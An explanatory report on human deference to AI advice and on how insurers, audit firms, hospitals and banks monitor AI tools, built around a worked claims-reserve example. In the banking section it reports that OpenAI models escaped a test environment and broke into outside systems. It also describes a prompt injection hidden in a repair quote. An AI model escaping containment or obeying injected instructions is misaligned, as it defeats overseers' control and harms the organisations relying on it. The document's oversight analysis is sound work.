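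The results may be too pessimistic for estimates. Participants in Yaniv and Kleinberger's study did learn without feedback, and Jones and colleagues suggest that people may learn more about an adviser from numbers than from a choice between two answers. A handler can see that £480,000 is absurd for a kitchen fire, but will probably not notice that a tool's estimates run 15% too high, and will have to wait a year or more for the final costs. The experiments also gave participants only five short conversations with an adviser, did not pay them for accuracy, and instructed the adviser to argue for whichever answer it was assigned.

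### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied people who could consult an AI assistant whenever they wanted. In three experiments, 1,372 people each worked on seven puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. The assistant, which ran on GPT-4o, had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation.

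In the first experiment, participants consulted the assistant on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People without an assistant solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with one solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. People with an assistant were also more confident, at 77% on average against 65% for people working alone, and their confidence did not fall significantly as the assistant gave more wrong answers. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI tool's output with little scrutiny.

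The 80% figure probably overstates the assistant's influence. The assistant's wrong answer was also the intuitive one, so the figure includes people who would have said 10p anyway. Participants gave no answer before consulting the assistant, so the number who changed their minds is unknown. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is better evidence of harm, but it understates the effect on people who used the assistant because it includes puzzles on which participants never opened it.

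The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often (72% of the time, against 75% without a limit), but it reduced their accuracy on a puzzle without the assistant from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, those under time pressure solved 71% of puzzles when the assistant was right and only 12% when it was wrong. A busy claims department could therefore gain more from a good tool than a quiet department would, but fewer of its staff would be able to catch the tool's mistakes.

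In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants, but still accepted most of them. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become more selective. Because the experiment combined payment and feedback, it doesn't show how much each contributed. Jones and colleagues varied feedback without paying for accuracy and showed that feedback alone can change behaviour.

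In the first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in a participant's trust in AI. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers. The link with trust gives some support to the idea that beliefs about machines matter, but general trust may reflect faith in a tool's accuracy as much as in its impartiality.

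### When deferring is rational

Shaw and Nave stress that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because relying on a statistically better system can be the best policy. *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary of their research from Wharton Executive Education, part of their business school, makes the same point about well-defined tasks in which AI is more accurate than people.

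In the first experiment, people solved 71% of the puzzles when the assistant was right and 32% when it was wrong. The assistant was right about half the time, so overall accuracy was about 51%, compared with 46% for people working alone. Even an assistant that was wrong on half the puzzles seems to have helped slightly, because people were wrong on more than half without it. But accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points while confidence rose by 12, so people became surer of their answers than the improvement justified.

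For an estimate, the sensible amount of deference depends on how large the tool's errors are compared with the person's own. Suppose the tool's typical error is £13,700 and the handler's is £23,700, that neither is biased, and that their errors are unrelated. The weight of advice that gives the smallest expected squared error is

23,700² / (23,700² + 13,700²) ≈ 0.75,

which is exactly what the handler did. If the handler's first estimates were as accurate as the tool's, the best weight would be 0.5 and the reserve would be £44,200. A weight of 0.75 is therefore neither good nor bad until someone has measured both errors.

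An insurer cannot use figures from the puzzle experiments. The researchers chose puzzles that were designed to mislead but whose answers a careful person can check within minutes, whereas no handler can check today what a claim will finally cost. They also set the assistant to be wrong half the time. People have better reason to follow a tool that errs less often, and fewer chances to discover its faults. The puzzles' numerical answers were also exact solutions rather than estimates under uncertainty.

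### Professionals and scores at work

Evidence from real workplaces shows much less deference. Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment in the 2021–22 admissions cycle at a selective US university, where staff saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. A statistical model produced the score by predicting the applicant's chance of admission from past decisions. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy from slightly different years of data and randomly chose which model's score staff saw. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants, with an average gap of about two points between the differing scores.

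If staff had deferred to the scores, they would have admitted more applicants when they saw the higher one. Where the models disagreed, staff admitted about 4.4% of applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was well within the range of chance (p = 0.21), and larger disagreements between the models did not consistently produce larger effects. The experiment rules out an average effect of more than about one percentage point. But because staff admitted only about 4% of applicants, a one-point effect would still raise a typical applicant's chances by about a quarter.

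This is direct evidence about numerical advice, and it comes from experienced staff making decisions that mattered. Admissions officers never learn what the "correct" decision was, yet the scores had little effect on them, so a lack of feedback does not create deference by itself. Several features of the job may have made them less likely to defer. They had essays, recommendation letters and background information that the models did not use. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. The scores also came with no supporting argument.

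Other field studies that Lee and colleagues review had mixed results. The call workers who used the faulty child-welfare tool were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though departing from it could require a supervisor's approval. Judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores, but they were lenient towards young defendants whom the tool rated as high risk, and they used the scores less over time. In a randomised trial of a separate pretrial assessment tool, showing judges its output had little overall effect on their decisions. By contrast, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that people monitoring an automated system were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

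A claims handler has some of the same protection against deference as the admissions officers, including experience and a file with details that the model was not given. But the handler can copy £48,400 straight into the claims system, whereas an admissions officer still has to turn a score into a decision. The admissions experiment also cannot show whether staff ignored the scores or used them but discounted differences of a point or two. To find out, the university would have needed to record each officer's judgement before showing them the score.

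## What IT security monitoring detects and what it misses

An organisation that wants to study how staff use an AI tool may already have logs of that use, which security teams keep to catch intruders, leaks and misuse. The logs therefore contain a lot about who used the tool and when, but almost nothing about whether its advice was right.

### What security teams collect

When someone asks a question of Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's workplace software, Microsoft creates an audit record with the user's identity, the time, the application and the files Copilot opened to write its answer, along with any sensitivity labels on those files. The record can include the model's name and version. It also has flags for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model past its safety rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads. None of the common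 fields Microsoft lists measures whether the answer was correct. Microsoft also lets reviewers display the text of prompts and responses.

Other software monitors activity around the tool. Access controls record sign-ins and limit which files each person can open. Data-loss software looks for sensitive information leaving the organisation, such as a medical report pasted into a public website. Microsoft's *Protect your organization's use of AI apps and data* recommends finding unapproved tools with a product that sends an alert when staff start using a new AI app, scores the app's risk and can block it. Operations staff check that the tool is running and responds quickly.

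*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, treats security as one of six kinds of monitoring. Two others are functionality, which covers whether a system still works as intended, and human factors, which covers how people interact with it. An organisation can monitor security well without monitoring either of these.

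### What triggers an alert

Most alert rules compare an event with a known sign of attack or with past use of the system. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists 29 alerts for AI applications and agents, none of which concerns a wrong estimate. Some respond to a known sign, such as a password in a model's response, a phishing link, or a connection through Tor, a network that hides where a user is. Others respond to a change, such as a surge in requests that may be an attempt to run up the organisation's bill.

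Several of these alerts go to the security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks. An analyst there decides whether the threat is real and may lock an account or cut off the tool. Some alerts will be false alarms. Microsoft warns that valid requests can trigger its alert for unusual access if they differ enough from earlier ones.

How to respond is less settled when an AI system behaves oddly without any sign of an attack. Participants in workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on said it was unclear what should happen after someone finds an anomaly, and asked who could act on it. A security analyst who found a doubtful repair estimate would also need to know what repairs cost.

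### A claim that passes every check

Suppose the insurer in the running example receives a claim for a burst pipe. At today's prices, a good estimate would be £40,000. The tool still uses last year's price table, and repair prices have since risen by about 18%, so it recommends £34,000, which is 15% too low. The handler's own first estimate is £38,000. The handler gives the advice a weight of 0.75, as before, and enters £35,000.

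The handler signs in from the usual office with the right password and has permission to open the file. The insurer has approved the tool and keeps the claim data on its own systems. A scan of the documents finds no hidden instructions, and the tool answers within two seconds. A further check compares the price table with a stored digital fingerprint and confirms that nobody has changed it, but the table should have been updated.

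Looking for unusual outputs would not catch the error either, because an estimate that uses last year's prices resembles last year's estimates. Loading the new table would raise estimates by about 18% overnight, so the correction would be more likely to set off an alert than the error was. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has a principle on monitoring a system's behaviour. According to a summary by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, this includes checking logs to see that the system behaves as expected. The insurer's tool would pass this check if those expectations came from last year's logs.

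The reserve is £5,000 too low. If the same thing happened on 2,000 similar claims, the insurer would be £10 million short.

Finding the fault requires comparing the estimates with information from outside the system. Recent repair invoices could expose it within days. Final costs would take a year, and the insurer would need them for many claims. If the tool's estimates typically miss by £12,000 even with the right prices, the average error over 16 settled claims has a standard error of 12,000 / √16 = £3,000. The tool's £6,000 shortfall is then twice the standard error, about where it becomes hard to dismiss as chance. Rao and colleagues list this as a general barrier to checking deployed systems, because the true answers often arrive late, cost a lot to obtain or never become available.

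The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US national bank supervisor, issued a framework in November 2026. In discussing it, National Law Review similarly points out that a bank may need to investigate an AI error even when its security monitoring finds no intrusion.

### Security monitoring and decision review compared

A security analyst can often recognise an attack from the log because it contains the leaked password or the forbidden connection, but a bad estimate usually looks like a good one until someone checks it against prices or costs.

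| | Security monitoring | Decision review |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Did anyone gain access, move data or interfere with the tool without permission? | Were the decisions that staff made with the tool's advice good ones? |
| Unit examined | An event, such as a sign-in, a prompt or a file transfer | A decision, usually alongside many similar ones |
| Evidence | Logs, permissions, known signs of attack and past patterns of use | The person's first judgement, the advice, the final choice, and facts from outside the system such as prices and final costs |
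| Time until an error shows | Seconds or minutes for a familiar attack, months for a careful intruder | Days if someone checks the inputs, a year or more if the reviewer must wait for outcomes |
| Expertise needed | Computer security | The subject of the decision (here, claims and repair costs) and statistics |
| Meaning of an alert | Someone may be attacking or misusing the system | The tool, or the way staff use it, may be making a group of decisions worse |

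The contrast has exceptions. An intruder who uses a stolen password and behaves like its owner may leave nothing unusual in the log. According to the UK government code, developers will probably discover poisoned training data only after training, if at all. Conversely, anyone can see on the screen that a negative repair cost is wrong.

Approval records can make security logs look more informative about decisions than they are. TechTarget distinguishes an audit trail from a decision trail. An audit trail shows that a system made a recommendation and a person approved it. A decision trail also preserves the evidence behind the recommendation and what the person saw. For the burst pipe, an audit trail would contain the handler's approval of £35,000, but not the first estimate of £38,000 or the fact that the screen did not show how old the prices were.

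### Where each depends on the other

A tampered document can cause a bad estimate, so it concerns both teams. If a repairer's quote contains an instruction in invisible text to add 20%, security software may catch it, because hidden instructions are a known form of attack. If a claimant changes £22,000 to £32,000 on a genuine quote, the software has nothing unusual to detect, but a reviewer could compare the file with the repairer's own copy. The reviewer may also need the security team's help. If the tool overestimates many claims from one repairer, the model may seem to be at fault until someone uses the audit record to find which documents it read and checks them for hidden instructions.

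A supplier can replace the model behind a tool without changing what users see on screen. Suppose estimates were on average 1% too low before the change and 15% too low afterwards, with equal numbers of similar claims in each period. A reviewer who does not know about the change sees an average underestimate of 8% and may look for a single cause that affected every claim. If the log records the model's version, the reviewer can separate the two periods.

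The UK government code would help here, although its purpose is security. It requires organisations that run AI systems to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use and to tell users before updating a model. It also recommends that developers log changes to system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. Changing those instructions can alter estimates even if the model stays the same.

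Unapproved AI tools can distort a decision review without anyone noticing. Rao and colleagues report that employees with access to approved AI tools may still use personal accounts to ask AI services some questions. If a handler does this on a personal phone, the insurer may have no record of it, and a reviewer will treat the resulting estimate as the handler's own. This can make an approved tool look less useful than it is. For example, an insurer might compare handlers who have a tool with handlers who do not, when the tool's advice reduces the average error by £2,000. If 30% of the second group secretly use a chatbot that helps just as much, the measured benefit falls to £1,400.

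Even where logs exist, they may not be kept long enough. Microsoft keeps Copilot audit logs for 180 days by default, though the period depends on the customer's licence and settings. The insurer in the example learns the final cost after a year, when the log that could help explain an error is gone. For AI applications from other companies, Microsoft charges by the number of audit records and also keeps them for 180 days. A reviewer has to arrange longer storage, or copy the useful fields into the decision record, well before the outcome is known.

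Timestamps are among the most useful of those fields. If the log records that a handler opened the tool's estimate at 10:02, and the claims system records that the handler entered a "first" estimate at 10:05, the reviewer should not treat the handler's estimate as independent of the advice.

### Keeping the full prompts

The text of a prompt can explain an error that a summary would leave unclear. For example, two handlers might get different estimates for the same claim because one asked what it would cost and the other asked what to reserve. A reviewer who sees only the estimates might blame the model for being inconsistent. A full response may also include the assumed inflation rate or the date of the prices.

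Claim files contain addresses, injuries and bank details, and handlers may copy any of these into a prompt. Storing full prompts puts that information in one place, where an intruder could steal it or a curious colleague could read it. Removing names reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that timestamps and activity details can help outsiders identify users, and that software for detecting personal information can miss sensitive material. They also cite legal limits on sharing logs that contain personal data, which could matter if the insurer wants its supplier to investigate a fault. If handlers think managers read every prompt, some may use AI on their own phones instead, where the insurer has no record of it.

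The insurer could store a few structured fields for every claim, such as the model version and the date of the price table, and keep full prompts only for a random sample. With 2,000 claims a year, a 5% sample gives 100 full prompts. A fault that affects 10% of claims would appear in about ten of them. A fault that affects 1% has roughly a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample, so the insurer would still need other checks for rare problems. It would also need to limit who can read the sample and delete it once the claims have settled and the review is finished.

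### What bank examiners ask first

In June 2026, CNA reported that two US banking regulators, the OCC and the Federal Reserve, had begun asking banks during routine examinations to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening. A central concern was whether AI systems could do or access more than the banks intended. Examiners asked how banks protected client data, whether suppliers and their subcontractors met the same standards as the banks, and whether banks had "kill switches" to shut systems down.

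By October, regulators were asking more about AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that US regulators asked banks what limits they placed on agents and how they could stop the agents. European supervisors were pressing banks on how they would recover from a serious attack.

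Banks responded with much the same priorities. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several banks tightened their controls after OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and broke into outside systems. The banks restricted agents' credentials and working time, and kept activity records where agents could not alter them. Protecting records in this way would also benefit a decision review.

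Some of the questions do concern oversight of decisions. CNA reports that examiners asked about human oversight and who had authority to intervene. Khaleej Times reports that they also asked whether banks could track and audit agents' decisions, and whether people remained involved in key ones. The answers can establish whether a person could have changed a decision, which matters for accountability. But the handler of the burst-pipe claim was involved and had authority to change the figure, and still entered £35,000.

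Both reports rely on unnamed sources and describe regulators as still gathering information. They may understate how much attention examiners give to accuracy. According to CNA, regulators are using existing frameworks, including those for model risk, under which banks already test whether their models work. These frameworks should cover a conventional credit-scoring model but may cover a language model less fully, because the agencies' revised model risk guidance of April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, as National Law Review notes.

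## What organisations monitor in practice

The insurer in the burst-pipe example would find its error only by comparing the tool's estimates with repair invoices or final costs. Regulators and researchers have asked two groups in some detail what they check once a tool is in use. The UK's largest accounting firms mainly counted how many people used their tools. Most US hospitals said they tested at least some of their models on their own data, but the survey did not cover whether the models improved anyone's decisions.

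### The six largest UK accounting firms

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, published its *Thematic Review* in June 2025. The review examined how BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC approve and monitor the automated tools they use in financial audits. It covered tools that help auditors assess risks or gather evidence. For example, a tool might search a company's ledger for unusual entries, leaving the auditor to decide which to investigate.

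Many of these tools were not AI, including data-analysis routines that firms had used for years. Others used machine learning to pick out risky transactions. Firms had also begun to use generative AI, but only for aids such as chatbots, which fell outside the review. The FRC requested the information in April 2024 and discussed it with the firms that summer, so the findings describe practice from more than two years ago.

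All six firms had a process for certifying a tool before launch, although some processes were less mature and had no written policy. Testers might compare the tool's output with the result they expected, or read its code. The tool owner and the team responsible for audit methods typically had to approve it, and firms often ran a pilot first. At some firms, older tools predated the formal process and had never gone through it.

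Only two firms recorded a tool's limits on the certification form. The others said they explained limits in training and guidance where relevant. To check later whether staff used a tool outside its limits, a reviewer needs to know what the limits were at the time. If the insurer had recorded on the form that the price table must be less than six months old, anyone checking the burst-pipe claim could have seen that the tool was no longer fit for use.

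After launch, the firms monitored only some of their more widely used tools, mainly to see how many audit teams were using them, "typically for licensing purposes". The FRC found "no formal monitoring" to quantify the tools' effect on audit quality. One firm set targets for how much staff used certain tools. Firms sometimes considered a tool's role when investigating why an audit had gone wrong.

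Firms usually recertified a tool only when someone changed it, and generally relied on the tool's owner to notice when a change required recertification. Two firms asked owners to confirm each year whether their tools had had any significant changes or problems. One firm required every tool to be recertified at least once every three years.

Recertifying a tool only when it changes would not have caught the burst-pipe error, because the tool stayed the same while repair prices rose. An annual confirmation would help only if the owner already knew about the problem. A three-year limit would eventually require someone to check the tool, but by then the insurer could have set thousands of reserves too low.

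### Is the effect too hard to measure?

Emily Jefferis, KPMG UK's head of audit quality, said that quantifying the AI tools' impact was a "subjective matter". caalley's *Big accounting firms fail to track AI impact on audit quality* (2025), a repost of a Financial Times report, quotes Jefferis as saying that KPMG uses a range of indicators to monitor the adoption of all its tools. The firm was close to its aim of giving every auditor AI for every engagement. Both statements concern how much auditors use the tools. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* suggests that one unnamed firm had indicators for the tools' contribution to quality, but this seems to be a misreading of the usage targets the FRC described.

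KPMG's objection has some merit. The obvious measure is the FRC's own inspections, which grade individual audits. The FRC inspected 116 audits in 2025–26, with no more than 20 at any one firm, according to its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*. At each of the four largest firms, at least 89% of the inspected audits needed no more than limited improvements.

Suppose a firm has 20 inspected audits, of which ten used a tool and ten did not, and that 90% of audits reach this standard without the tool. If the tool makes no difference, the gap between the two groups has a standard error of

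√(0.9 × 0.1 / 10 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 10) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percentage points. Even a perfect tool could raise the success rate by only 10 points, so one year of inspections could not reliably detect the benefit. The comparison could also be unfair, because teams may use the tool mainly on companies with well-kept data, which are easier to audit anyway.

The objection is weaker for a single task. A firm can check whether the ledger entries a tool flagged contained errors, and whether the tool missed errors that auditors found by other means. FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), guidance published alongside the review, gives a hypothetical example. A tool flags some entries because their values are unusual for entries with the same description. The auditors find that the values are correct, so they suspect the entries the tool did not flag. Those turn out to have the wrong descriptions, although the transactions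 are genuine. If auditors recorded such cases, the firm could learn where the tool tends to go wrong.

### Developments since the review

The caalley repost also reports the FRC as saying that firms had begun to modernise their oversight since the review started. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) suggests, but does not require, monitoring the quality of a tool's outputs, its patterns of failure and their effect on audit quality, which it says "may provide valuable information". It also lists poor performance and the passage of time among possible reasons to certify a tool again, and recertifying for either reason could reveal that a tool had fallen out of date.

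By July 2026, some firms were using generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write up the results, although the FRC had seen only limited use in the audits it inspected. The FRC has announced a review of how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI, and plans to publish its observations. ICAEW, an accountancy body that also inspects audits, reports in *Audit monitoring insights 2026* that some firms assess the effectiveness of their audit IT in an annual quality review. Effectiveness here could mean anything from whether the software is reliable to whether it improves audits.

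KPMG has since made a more direct comparison. The Irish Times' *AI asked 'better questions' than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026) reports that the firm used more than 100 AI agents to audit an unnamed FTSE 250 company while its accountants carried out a conventional audit. KPMG did not rely on the AI audit when it signed off the accounts. Cath Burnet, its UK head of audit, said the AI went much deeper in several cases and sometimes asked better questions. In one area, a person had to step in after an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. PwC has run several similar tests.

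Auditing the same company twice avoids the problem that some companies are easier to audit than others. But this was one audit, and the account comes from KPMG, which ran it and hopes to sell the service. To judge whether the AI's questions were better, KPMG would need to know whether they uncovered errors its accountants had missed. It plans to extend the project to as many as 20 larger audits, which would provide more evidence if it records the differences.

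### US hospitals

Hospitals use predictive models to estimate risks such as a patient's chance of readmission. The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about their technology each year, with funding from the US health department. From April to September 2024, 2,253 of 4,376 non-federal general hospitals responded, or about 51%. The association addressed the survey to chief executives and asked that the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT complete it.

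*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) describes survey questions about what proportion of its predictive AI each hospital had evaluated using its own or its health system's data. The questions covered accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers from hospitals whose electronic patient records included predictive AI.

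| Check in 2024 | All or most models | Some or a few models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

About 3% to 5% of hospitals said they did not carry out a given check. Far more respondents did not know whether their hospital did, although each was supposed to be the best-informed person on the subject. At some of those hospitals, a clinical team may have evaluated the models without telling the IT department. Chang and colleagues found that 66% of hospitals made a dedicated committee or task force accountable for evaluation, and 41% named IT staff.

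Checks became more common between 2023 and 2024. Chang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals testing all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. A study led by Paige Nong, published in Health Affairs in January 2025, used the 2023 survey and found comparable rates. Healthcare Dive reports that 65% of hospitals in the study used predictive models, and that 61% of these had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. The question about monitoring after launch was new in 2024, so it has no earlier figure.

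Everson and colleagues counted how many of the three checks each hospital applied to most or all of its models. Their sample also included hospitals whose models were not connected to patient records. About 47% of hospitals did all three checks and 33% did none, though the 33% probably includes many hospitals whose respondent did not know the answer. Of the hospitals that did none, 28% were already using a language model within their patient records.

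Hospitals were more likely to test models they had built themselves than models that came with their records software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Richer hospitals and those in larger groups also tested more often. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons Nong's team suggested hospitals might skip testing, including cost, a lack of technical skill or financial incentive, and a belief that nobody requires it. A hospital that buys a model may also assume that the supplier has tested it, but the patients in the supplier's tests may differ from the hospital's own.

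A hospital that tests every model for accuracy may still not learn whether the models improve care. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 30 of 100 flagged patients will return to hospital if nobody intervenes. Nurses telephone all 100 and prevent 12 of those readmissions, so only 18 patients return. In a simple accuracy check, the model would appear to have overestimated the risk, whereas it would have appeared exactly right if the nurses had ignored it.

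The survey did not define monitoring after launch in terms of staff decisions. One hospital could have answered yes because it compared readmissions before and after introducing a model, and another because it checked each month that the model's scores still matched outcomes. The percentages are of hospitals, not patients or models. Chang and colleagues adjusted the results for differences such as size and location between hospitals that responded and those that did not, but this cannot correct for any tendency of more careful hospitals to respond.

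### Banks and listed companies

Banks have been checking models for longer than hospitals have. Chang and colleagues compare hospitals' use of several evaluators with best practice in finance, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors form three separate lines of defence. Having several lines of defence helps only if one of them examines the decisions made with AI advice. US examiners' questions in 2026 were mainly about other things.

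Company reports show a similar emphasis on security. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026) summarises the FRC's latest review of governance reporting by 100 UK listed companies. Of these, 97 listed cybersecurity among their principal risks, and 68 considered AI in some form. Some of the 68 mentioned AI because it could make cyberattacks worse. These are disclosures of risk, so whether a company mentions AI advice does not show how carefully, if at all, it checks that advice.

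### Why organisations count use

Use of an AI tool is easy to count because the software records it. On the first day after launch, an insurer can see how many claims handlers opened the tool. Within a month, it can see whether they finish claims faster, and a short questionnaire will show whether they like the tool. Judging the reserves they set takes far longer and requires someone who understands claims.

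Use and time also affect budgets directly. A firm that pays for each user wants to know which licences nobody needs, and saved hours can reduce staff costs or fees. The Irish Times reports that KPMG International negotiated a lower fee from its own auditor by arguing that AI would make the work cheaper. Nobody could have argued for a lower fee on the basis of better audit judgement, because nobody had a figure for the improvement.

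If the insurer's tool cuts the time a handler spends on a claim from 40 minutes to 30, it saves about 333 hours over 2,000 claims, and the saving appears in the first monthly report. The tool could also leave the reserves on those claims £10 million short, and the report would not show it. The report would also count the burst-pipe claim as a success, because the handler opened the estimate, followed most of it and finished quickly.

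Staff satisfaction is also a poor measure of accuracy. Staff who answer a questionnaire about a tool may be reporting their confidence, and in Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment, confidence rose more than accuracy did.

Responsibility for measuring results can also be unclear. The accounting firms often took tools from their global networks, and the FRC said that responsibility for monitoring those tools should be defined. A UK office may assume that the global team is checking the results, while the global team sees only how many offices use the tool.

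Usage figures still have a purpose. A tool cannot improve decisions if nobody uses it, and a sudden drop in use may be the first sign that staff have found a fault. Reviewers also need to know which decisions involved the tool. Setting a target for use is riskier than monitoring it, because staff can meet the target by accepting advice they should have questioned.

### Reviews that do not mention the tool

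An organisation can review its decisions thoroughly without recording that AI contributed to them. Accounting firms inspect their own audits and investigate the causes of poor ones, and hospitals review deaths and complications. An insurer's senior handlers may reread a sample of claim files every quarter. Any of these reviews could expose bad AI advice, but a survey about AI monitoring might not count them. The accounting firms may therefore have checked audits in which staff used AI tools, even though the FRC found that they did no formal monitoring of the tools' effect.

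Organisations can find a problem through such reviews and still misidentify its cause. Suppose the insurer's senior handlers reread 100 files and find that 20 reserves were clearly too low. If the files do not record who used the tool, the insurer may conclude that its handlers need more training. Suppose instead the files show that reserves were too low on 18 of the 60 claims handled with the tool (30%) and on two of the 40 handled without it (5%). The insurer should then look at the tool first, but it should also check whether the claims were comparable, because handlers may have used the tool mainly for difficult ones.

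## Testing the advice against outcomes

If reserves are too low more often on claims handled with the tool, the insurer needs to know whether the tool's own estimates were too low. It can compare them with the claims' final costs, a method that the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls outcomes analysis. The insurer first decides what the estimate should represent and what an error costs. It then records each decision, draws a sample of claims, waits for the final costs or finds a substitute for them, and measures the errors. It acts if the result crosses a threshold that it set before seeing any results.

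### What the estimate should represent

The question of what a claim will cost can have several good answers, because a few claims cost far more than the rest. *Joint Model Prediction and Application to Individual-Level Loss Reserving* (Okine, Frees and Shi, 2021) examines property claims by local governments in Wisconsin. Half of the closed claims cost $2,203 or less, but the average was $14,133.

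Suppose a tool could not tell these claims apart and had to give all of them the same estimate. If the insurer judged the tool by average absolute error, the best-scoring estimate would be the median, $2,203, and the reserves would cover only 16% of the total cost. Under average squared error, it would be the mean, $14,133, and the reserves would equal the total cost. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) therefore recommends telling forecasters in advance either how their errors will be scored or which figure to give, such as the mean or a percentile. Scoring forecasts with a measure that doesn't match the requested figure can lead to "grossly misguided conclusions" (*Coherence and elicitability*, 2013).

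The insurer also has to define which costs count. If the tool predicts only repair costs but the claims system adds £6,000 of legal fees, a perfect estimate will look £6,000 too low.

### The decision record

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Type and size of claim | Where do the errors concentrate? |
| Handler's first estimate, with the time of entry | What would the handler have done alone? |
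| Tool's estimate and range, unrounded, with the time the handler opened them | How accurate was the advice, and did the first estimate really come first? |
| Model version, prompt, settings and date of the data | Which version of the tool gave this advice? |
| What the screen showed | What could the handler have known about the tool's uncertainty? |
| Final reserve | How far did the handler move? |
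| Reason for accepting or changing the advice | Did the handler know something the tool did not? |
| Final cost and date of settlement | How far out were the three figures, and how long did the answer take? |
| Chance that the claim had of entering the review sample | How many other claims does this one stand for? |

A reason is useful only if someone can check it. A reviewer can't check "professional judgement", but can check "thatched roof, and the tool has no field for it", which identifies a specific gap in the tool's inputs.

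The insurer should also record when the tool gives no estimate, because a tool that skips difficult claims can look more accurate than it is. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked language models for 400 statistics on health, personality and jobs. At its lowest reasoning setting, DeepSeek-Reasoner gave usable answers to only 11% of the questions, mostly easier ones, with a median error of 6%. At the highest setting, it answered all of them, with a median error of 24%.

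### Measuring the error

For each claim, the error is the tool's estimate minus the final cost, so a negative error means the estimate was too low. Here are five invented claims.

| Claim | Tool's estimate | Final cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £48,400 | £52,000 | −£3,600 |
| B | £20,000 | £17,000 | +£3,000 |
| C | £34,000 | £44,000 | −£10,000 |
| D | £61,000 | £55,000 | +£6,000 |
| E | £15,000 | £16,400 | −£1,400 |

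The average error, or bias, shows whether the tool's estimates tend to be too high or too low:

bias = sum of errors / number of claims = −£6,000 / 5 = −£1,200.

The average absolute error ignores the signs and shows how far out a single estimate tends to be:

average absolute error = sum of errors without their signs / number of claims = £24,000 / 5 = £4,800.

Adding £1,200 to each of these five estimates would remove the bias, but the average absolute error would only fall to £4,560.

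Sometimes errors in one direction do more harm. Okine and colleagues note that reserves set too low can lead an insurer to charge too little for its policies and put its solvency at risk, while reserves set too high raise its cost of capital. If the insurer decides that each pound of underestimate is three times as harmful as a pound of overestimate, it can use a weighted loss:

average weighted loss = (3 × total underestimate + 1 × total overestimate) / number of claims
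= (3 × £15,000 + £9,000) / 5 = £10,800.

The weights also change which estimate is best. With weights of 3 and 1, the expected loss is lowest when the estimate is the 75th percentile, meaning the final cost should fall below it three times in four (3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75). The insurer should use this measure only if it wants the estimate itself to include a safety margin, because otherwise it would mark down an accurate tool for leaving the margin out.

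A high correlation between estimates and costs does not rule out bias. In the Wisconsin data, experts' initial estimates put the closed claims in nearly the same order as their final costs, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But the estimates averaged $9,545, about a third below the average cost. The median estimate was slightly above the median cost, so the shortfall came from the expensive claims.

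In *One-Shot Individual Claims Reserving* (2026), payments on two claims that grew unexpectedly were equal to nearly three-quarters of a model's total shortfall. The paper objects to calling them outliers because they were real claims that the insurer had to pay. The total therefore has to include them, but reporting the results both with and without them would show how much depends on two cases.

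### Setting a threshold

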